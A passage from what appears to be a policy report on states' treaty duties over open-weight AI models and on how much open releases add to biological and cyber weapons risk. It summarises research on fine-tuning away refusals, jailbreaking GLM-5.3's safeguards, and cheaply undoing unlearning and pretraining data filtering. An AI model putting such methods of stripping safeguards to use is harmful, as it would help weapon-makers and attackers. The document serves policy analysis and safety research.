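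The third duty may matter more for published models. "Related materials" include technology that someone could use to design or produce a weapon, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. Since governments write their own control lists, each has considerable freedom to decide whether model weights count as related materials. In Resolution 1977 of 2011, the Council also recognised the need to control access to information that people could use for such weapons. But in the preamble to Resolution 1540, it affirmed that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in technology, and that peaceful aims should not serve as a cover for proliferation.

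These four texts cover neither radiological weapons nor cyberattacks. The three governments have made only a voluntary promise on cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN expert group with American, Chinese and French members agreed that states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools, and the General Assembly endorsed its report. An open-weight model that is good at programming is not obviously a malicious tool, although someone could turn it into one.

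### What the governments have pledged since 2023

Political pledges do name AI. They do not bind in law, but they record which dangers a government has admitted it knows about.

All three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. It had 29 signatories, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The signatories expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology but set no limits.

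At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and a larger group of ministers signed a second statement the next day. The United States and France signed both, but China signed neither. The ministers acknowledged that an advanced model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They stressed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions and Resolution 1540. No other American or French pledge described here connects AI so directly to the treaties.

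The ministers also planned to work out, in time for the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards. But that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, focused on other issues, and CSIS describes its closing statement as very short and mainly about access to AI. China signed the statement, but Britain refused, partly because it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

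France's newest pledge is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) of 9 November. Its signers want advanced AI to be safe and "widely available to all". In the copy that the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they accept a collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions, and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

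Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call together with ten companies, but the United States and China did not, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak. The promised shutdown mechanisms would also do little about weights that are already public.

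### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have promised each other even less. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They would also use it to discuss AI's risks and benefits. They scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

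Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November dialogue led to anything, let alone a commitment on weapons.

The September agreement commits the two governments to talk, but not to test models or withhold them from release. The channel could still matter in a weapons case, because a government that has received a warning can no longer say it did not know.

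### What the companies have pledged

On 29 September 2026, three days after the two governments announced their channel, Trump and the heads or presidents of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, are all American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

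The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do, during training and deployment.
- An internal team to check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

Its wording on weapons is brief. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text as saying that the internal controls should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". "Biosecurity" presumably includes biological weapons. The companies promise to monitor a model that could help someone make such a weapon, but not to withhold it. They can fully monitor an open-weight model only before they publish it.

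The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signers accept that laws may eventually make sense (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards.

Trump's signature does not make the accord a promise by the United States to other countries. A leader's public statement can bind a state only if it is made with the intention to be legally bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this rule and held that statements by the French president and his ministers had committed France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

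The main European and Chinese open-weight developers have signed different pledges. Mistral and Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below them. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 both signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which include testing models for severe threats. Mistral also signed the Paris Call, but it is less clear whether any Chinese company did.

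A government can point to these voluntary pledges by companies as evidence that it has encouraged care, but they do not fulfill its own duties. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt and enforce laws, and a company can drop a pledge without breaking any law.

### A funded model in a stranger's hands

Suppose a government pays a university laboratory to train Plover, an open-weight model for teaching chemistry and biology, and the laboratory publishes the weights. Eight months later, a man in another country downloads Plover, trains away its refusals and uses it to help make a toxin weapon. Police arrest him before he finishes. Toxins fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the government cannot avoid its obligations by arguing over which one applies.

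The first legal question is whether the man's attempt counts as the government's own act. The general rules are in the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. The attempt fails the test of state direction or control because nobody in this government had heard of the man. The ICJ has applied this test strictly. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts.

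The grant to the laboratory is the government's own act, however. Whether it was unlawful depends on which of three tests applies.

#### Intentional assistance

Under the first test, the government broke its promise if it paid for Plover in order to help someone get a weapon. The proof might be a message in which an official asked the laboratory to keep weapons research in the training data because a friendly militia wanted it. A grant for teaching chemistry shows no such purpose, however useful the altered model was to the man. Nor did the government "encourage" him, since encouraging a laboratory to publish a model is different from encouraging anyone to make a toxin.

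Handing out information can count as encouragement. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had encouraged abuses by giving the contras a manual on psychological operations. The court considered it relevant whether abuses by the recipients were likely or foreseeable. The laboratory released Plover to everyone for teaching, so the comparison with the manual is weak. It would be much stronger if officials had sent the model, with instructions, to a group they knew was looking for toxins.

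#### Knowing aid

Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act and would itself be acting wrongfully by doing the same thing. The test does not mention purpose. Article 16 does not apply in this case because the man works for himself.

If he instead works for a foreign government's secret weapons programme, the wrongfulness condition is easy to meet, because both governments have renounced such weapons. The knowledge condition is harder to meet, because when officials approved the grant, they may have known that somebody might misuse Plover one day, but not that this programme would. The Commission's commentary is stricter than the article, requiring the aiding state to have intended to make the wrongful act easier. Harriet Moynihan argued in a 2016 Chatham House paper that a state should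 not escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the evidence. On her view, officials who cancelled a test for fear of the result would be in a worse position than officials who had never thought of one, provided there was already credible evidence of the other state's plans.

The answer also changes over time. If intelligence officers report that the weapons programme is using Plover, and the government then pays for a more capable version and has it published, it can no longer claim ignorance, though it might still say the new version was for teachers. A warning through the American and Chinese incident channel could therefore have legal consequences, even though neither government set up the channel for that purpose.

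#### Due diligence

The third test is about care and doesn't require proof of a bad motive. The ICJ explained what a duty to prevent involves in its 2007 ruling that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. A state must use the means reasonably available to it once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends largely on its ability to influence the people concerned, and it is not responsible merely because the harm occurred. The court warned that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with such a duty, so applying the same standard to the weapons treaties is an inference, though a reasonable one.

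The strength of the government's defence then depends largely on what it did before Plover came out. If it made the grant conditional on a worst-case fine-tuning test, and the retrained model gave no more help than a textbook, it has a good defence even if the man later got more help from Plover than the testers did. If it paid for a powerful biology model and never asked for a test, its defence is much weaker. If a test had shown serious help with toxins and officials let the laboratory publish anyway, it would have very little defence.

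Some duties would continue after the release. Officials could ask hosting sites to remove the altered version, warn other governments and tighten controls on the materials the man had bought. Due diligence would not require them to recall the copies, because that would be impossible.

The man's location makes it harder to bring a claim against the funding government, because the duty to prevent in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention fell on the country where he was working. A lawyer would have to rely on another rule, such as the duty under Resolution 1540 to control the spread of weapons technology, or the rule in the ICJ's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The laboratory did publish from the government's territory, but the claimant would again have to prove that the government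 acted knowingly.

### If the government only permitted the release

If a private company trained Plover with its own money and the government only let it publish, the tests of intentional assistance and knowing aid would be almost irrelevant, because the government would have given nothing. The ICJ made a similar distinction in the Srebrenica case between complicity, which requires some positive action, and failure to prevent a crime, which can consist of doing nothing.

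Due diligence still applies, but the available measures differ. A government that pays for a model can require a test in the contract, while one that only permits the release needs a law, a regulator or some informal means of pressure.

| Test | What it needs | If the government funded Plover | If it only permitted the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional assistance | Support given in order to help someone get a weapon | Not met unless officials had that purpose | Almost impossible to meet |
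| Knowing aid | Aid to another state, with knowledge of its wrongful act | Not met for a private stranger; possible if officials keep funding the model after learning that a state weapons programme uses it | Very unlikely, because the government gave no aid |
| Due diligence | A serious risk that officials knew or should have known about, and reasonable measures they failed to take | Depends mainly on testing and the terms of the grant | Depends mainly on the government's legal powers and whether it used them |

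A government that is less involved in a release therefore does not always owe less care. If the duty depends on a state's ability to influence a developer, a state that gives a company no money but can summon its managers may have to do more than one that gives a small grant to an independent laboratory. Beijing mostly permits DeepSeek's releases, but it could stop one more easily than Washington could stop one of Amazon's.

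### How strictly to read "assist"

The argument that promoting open weights breaks these promises starts with the wording of the treaties. The bans on assistance in the biological and chemical weapons conventions do not mention intention or knowledge, and the phrase "in any way" suggests that the drafters wanted no gaps. On this view, a government that sponsors a release knows that it cannot take the weights back and that somebody will remove the model's refusals. It also cannot call the danger unforeseeable, because the United States and France acknowledged it in Seoul, and in 2025 China's own AI safety framework listed the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. It would therefore matter little that the government had no particular weapons maker in mind.

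The opposing lawyer would reply that assisting means helping a particular person or project, and that a publisher of weights has neither in mind. If every contribution to a weapon counted as assistance, governments would break the treaties by paying for chemistry textbooks, even though they have also promised to share science. National practice supports this narrower reading. Congress made assisting with chemical weapons a crime only when it is done knowingly, and the Australia Group's export controls exempt technology already in the public domain. The locksmith comparison also assumes that a model gives a weapon-maker useful help, but most models provide little that a library would not.

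Governments have faced a similar problem with research papers. In 2011 a Dutch team, partly funded by the American government, produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. American advisers first asked the scientists to leave out details, but a majority later accepted a revised paper. The Dutch government required the team to get an export licence before sending the paper to a journal, and granted one in 2012. No state appears to have accused the United States of breaking Article III by funding the work, which supports the narrower reading of "assist". But the Dutch government treated publication as something a state can examine and, if necessary, stop. Due diligence might require states to treat the release of a dangerous model the same way.

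The narrower reading is probably the better one, since the strict one would make much ordinary science illegal. Under the narrower reading, governments may promote open-weight models but may not ignore what those models can do. The treaties contain no danger threshold, so supporters of one cannot claim that it is already law, but they can argue that a government that never looks for a serious risk is not taking reasonable care. Governments that would rather control materials must already do so under Resolution 1540, but those controls do not excuse them if they knowingly help someone in another way.

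No international court or tribunal appears to have decided whether a state can break these promises by publishing a model, paying for one or allowing its release, and one may never get the chance. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance. France withdrew its own in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests, and the United States ended its acceptance during the case Nicaragua brought against it. The biological and nuclear weapons treaties do not themselves give the court jurisdiction, and the chemical weapons treaty requires both sides to agree before a dispute can go to the court.

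## How much an open-weight release adds to weapons risk

Whether a release creates a serious enough risk to call for action under due diligence depends largely on what a weapon-maker could use instead. Marginal risk is therefore a comparison, and people who disagree about its size often have different baselines in mind:

- Books and the internet: what could someone do without any AI model?
- Hosted models: what could someone get from ChatGPT or Claude, given that the provider may refuse, notice the requests or close the account?
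- Open models from other countries: what could someone download anyway if this government stopped its own developers from publishing?

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Ten would succeed with books and the internet, 20 with hosted models, and 28 with the best foreign open model. A new American open model would raise the number to 30. The release would therefore add 20 successes compared with books and the internet, ten compared with hosted models, or two compared with the best foreign open model.

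An official deciding about this release should care most about the two, since the other models stay available either way. But if officials approve every release on that basis, the small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

In 2024, NTIA used the first two baselines and found that no model of the time, open or hosted, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding is out of date, at least for written work in biology.

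### Biology trials with novices and experts

OpenAI ran one of the first controlled uplift trials, published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using the internet alone. Specialists marked the answers out of ten for accuracy. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

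Later models helped more. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them.

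These trials measure what people can write down, so they don't show whether people could do the work. Active Site, a research organisation, tested that in a laboratory in summer 2025 and published the results as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It recruited 153 novices for tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

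This trial is the best evidence that written advice does not give a beginner a virologist's skills, but there were so few successes in either group that it could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

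The participants also used models from mid-2025. The best open models now score higher than those on general tests, so the trial cannot show what a beginner could do with a model downloaded today. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might turn good advice into results more easily.

### Comparing models with experts

It is cheaper to test the model and compare its score with specialists' scores. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

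Such a test can show that a model can answer questions whose answers are hard to look up, but not that a novice would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill for laboratory work. The results of the virology examination and the laboratory trial are compatible, because a model can answer questions better than a specialist while a novice using it still fails in the laboratory.

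Government evaluators have published less about open models in biology than in cybersecurity. The main public result is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on Zhipu's open-weight model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

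CAISI also gave the models ordinary science tests, and GLM-5.2 scored close to the best models. It scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On another science test it scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for the leading American models. If dangerous biology depends mainly on general scientific knowledge, the hosted models' advantage may be small, but these tests did not measure that. Models also now score so highly on the graduate-level questions that the test hardly separates them.

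The French non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### RAND's assessment and the argument over tacit knowledge

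Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have published evidence on both sides. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. At the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

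Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by practice and cannot easily write down. Many safety assessments have treated the need for such knowledge as a barrier that a chatbot cannot remove. Brent and McKelvey point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. They also examine past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put all of it into words.

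Brent and McKelvey questioned three models about recovering live poliovirus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. One was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published in July 2024. If they are right, this help has been freely downloadable for more than two years, and a new release adds to it only if the newer model is better or easier to use.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even well-funded programmes struggled because tacit scientific knowledge spreads through teams working together and is easily lost. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and educated members, but its biological attacks failed.

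The main weakness of RAND's 2025 assessment is its lack of a comparison group. Accurate instructions from a model show that the information is available, but a motivated person might have found it elsewhere. Brent and McKelvey could also judge the answers with knowledge that a novice lacks, and evidence from explosives chemistry may not apply to growing viruses. Active Site's trial is evidence against their conclusion for beginners with eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about someone who will work on the project for a year, as the Norwegian bomber's example suggests a determined person might.

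Both sides could be partly right. If models help people with some training much more than they help novices, most of the risk added by a release would come from a fairly small group, and trials with novices would not measure the risk from that group.

### Cyberattacks and the gap in months

Cyber capabilities are easier to measure because evaluators can let the model attack a test system and see whether it succeeds. They usually report how many months the model lags behind hosted models.

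The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

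AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeded in them might still fail against a bank. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made the gap look slightly larger than it is.

Three months later, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open models on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, at a level the best hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two groups used different tests, so open models had not necessarily fallen further behind since July. Hosted models had also made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that it could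 not use its estimate to predict when open models would match that jump.

How many months an open-weight model trails the leaders is a poor guide to what an attacker could do during those months. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code, while Kimi K3 managed none. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a small, badly defended simulated company network without human help. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

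GLM-5.3, released in August, is more worrying. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes some time before users receive them. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

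The Firefox experiment shows what an open model can do, but the model adds less than that, because a skilled person could also work backwards from a fix and a leading hosted model might do it better. Open models differ from hosted ones mainly in how well their use can be controlled. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers chose the techniques and work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. However, CAISI and the British institute had also found that safeguards on earlier models from Zhipu and Moonshot did not stop the models from developing attacks.

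A release can also add to the risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives nobody a new ability. AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker targeting a thousand small companies might prefer a mediocre model that is nearly free.

### Would one country's restraint matter?

Supporters of open release often argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because another country would publish one as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides figures for testing this argument. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many general benchmarks.

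On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score among open models, at 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The American model's lag was therefore 84 days longer.

If Amazon had never published Ergo, anyone could still download Kimi, the most capable open model, so the best available score would be the same. This would be true even if every other American developer had also withheld its models.

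If Moonshot alone had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best remaining model would be either Ergo or a Chinese model that scores between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag would be at most 84 days longer. If no Chinese company had published anything, Ergo would probably lead, and the lag would be 177 days unless Mistral or another developer in a third country had a better model.

| Withheld | Best open model left | Lag behind public closed models |
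|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| All American open models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo or another Chinese model | 93 to 177 days |
| All Chinese open models | Ergo, or a better model from a third country | At most 177 days |
| All American and Chinese open models | A model from a third country | Probably more than 177 days |

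By this measure, American restraint alone gains no time, while Chinese restraint alone gains up to 12 weeks. If both countries held back, the gain would probably exceed 12 weeks, because Ergo could no longer replace Kimi. American restraint therefore helps only as part of an agreement with China, and the American models that make little difference now would undermine Chinese restraint if China held back.

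How much a twelve-week delay matters depends on how dangerous the model is. The online essay estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year. At that rate, a delay of 84 days would prevent about 23,000 deaths. The estimate is very uncertain, and nobody has shown that Kimi K3.1 Pro is such a model. For a model without that ability, a delay would mostly keep useful software from people for twelve weeks.

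The calculation also wrongly treats each country's releases as independent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, American companies are helping to create the foreign alternatives that make their own releases look harmless. If American developers build on Chinese models, Chinese restraint in releasing them could also slow the development of American open models.

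Lags also change over time. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because a month passed without a better open model. A decision to stop publishing weights would now affect only the successors of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, because existing copies already give everyone at least those two models' capabilities.

### Why general scores are a poor guide to weapons

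The most serious limit of Raschka's index is that it does not measure weapons capability, where an open model may be further behind or closer than its general score suggests. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index when it came out, but it failed on all 41 Chrome flaws, while the leaders succeeded on about half. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind American models overall but only about four months behind in cyber capabilities.

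Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Epoch AI, using its own general index, estimated that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

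A model could also be especially good in one dangerous field without having a high general score. Suppose Ergo knew more virology than Kimi does, perhaps because Amazon had trained it for drug companies. Withholding Ergo would then reduce the biological risk even though Kimi has the higher overall score. Nobody has published evidence that Ergo does know more virology, but a government that wanted to use foreign models to excuse a release would need to test both models in the same weapons-related field, preferably after worst-case fine-tuning.

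### Known cases of misuse

Real cases could settle some of these arguments, but few are public and most concern cybercrime. The clearest confirmed case is from Ukraine, where the government's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that someone had emailed malicious software called LameHug to Ukrainian officials. Once on a computer, the software used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write the commands for finding and copying files. The team attributed LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

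The LameHug case is limited evidence about open weights. The malware reached the model through a service on Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access, and a competent programmer could have written the commands. The attackers used the open model much like a hosted one and probably gained little.

Criminals also sell chatbots advertised as having no restrictions. The seller of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, reportedly based it on GPT-J, an open model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined newer products with the same name and found that one ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and another on Grok, a hosted model. The existence of these tools does not show how many attacks they made possible.

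Other cases remain allegations or turned out to be research. NTIA noted only that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. For a study, researchers at New York University built a ransomware prototype that ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. The security company ESET announced its discovery of the ransomware in August 2025, and reporters called it the first of its kind, but no criminal is known to have used it.

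There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an open-weight model to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., October 2026) still treated the first major terrorist attack made possible by AI as a future event.

The public record is biased in favour of open models, however. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic discovered this because it could monitor its own model, and it then banned the accounts. Nobody could have caught the hackers that way if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers. A count of known cases therefore cannot show that people misuse hosted models more often than open ones.

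### Which baseline helps which position

The comparison with books and the internet best supports the case for controlling materials and laboratories. Most of Active Site's participants failed at the lab work even though they had detailed advice available, which suggests that a lack of skill and materials holds beginners back more than a lack of information does. Each planning trial in which the model makes a large difference weakens this argument, and it hardly applies to cyberattacks, where the model can do much of the work itself.

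Supporters of a danger threshold have their strongest argument when they compare an open model with hosted ones. Even if a hosted model is six months ahead, its provider can watch for an attack and stop it, so an older model without those controls may be more useful to a criminal. The argument gets stronger as hosted safeguards improve. Publishing GLM-5.3 adds little risk if attackers can already misuse Claude easily, but a great deal if they cannot.

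People who want the United States to lead in open models rely on the third baseline, which compares a release with other countries' open models. For now, that comparison supports their case, because Ergo probably adds little to what a weapon-maker could get from the best model already available to download. France could make the same argument for Mistral's Large 4, which is well behind both Kimi and Ergo at programming, if tests also showed it well behind in biology and cybersecurity. Beijing cannot make this argument for the leading open model unless it argues that an American company would catch up within about 12 weeks.

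Washington would lose the argument too if its policy put an American model in the lead.

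## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

The risk an open-weight model adds depends partly on whether it still refuses to help with weapons after people download it. Only safeguards built into the weights have a chance of lasting, because whoever runs the model can switch off those placed around it, such as a program that screens questions and answers.

### Trained refusals

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, when it has already learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place. A little more training can therefore remove the refusals cheaply, without making the model noticeably worse.

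Before releasing its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI altered a version of it to remove its refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its abilities on general tests. People who want to misuse a model do not need to alter it themselves. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without their refusals, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test of how much models would help terrorists. In that test, such versions had almost no safeguards left.

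Researchers have looked for sturdier methods, including unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Its developers often report that it survives retraining on thousands of examples. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even the best methods fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. In each step, the computer processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

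### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter the training data, removing documents about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to teach it, which takes more work than getting it to stop refusing requests.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8–9% of all documents. In the last stage of training, a looser version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

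The researchers tested the models on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, because picking the longest answer had scored 46%. On the harder of their two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

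The researchers then retrained the models on the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. This is encouraging for derivative models, since most people who adapt a model don't want to make it dangerous.

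Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a particular scientific paper, but hardly at all without it. Given the summaries, the filtered models answered well. A further safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

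O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for one question and one paper, but it is less reassuring for a long project, in which a model with a search tool might find and compare hundreds of papers faster than a novice could. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search for information on it as well as a model that has it.

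### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, even at ten thousand steps. The estimate assumes that the misuser knows how to retrain a model and has suitable text, which may be harder to get than the money.

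The leading open models are much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many. If the cost rose in proportion to size, retraining a filtered model as large as Kimi K3 would cost up to $40,000. This is only a rough guess, but an organised group could afford a sum of that order.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also experimented on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on many viruses as a safeguard. When the researchers trained models without viral proteins, the models became worse at predicting those proteins, and the largest lost the most, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But most of the loss was in a single family of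 viruses, and retraining on the missing data almost entirely reversed it. The retraining cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

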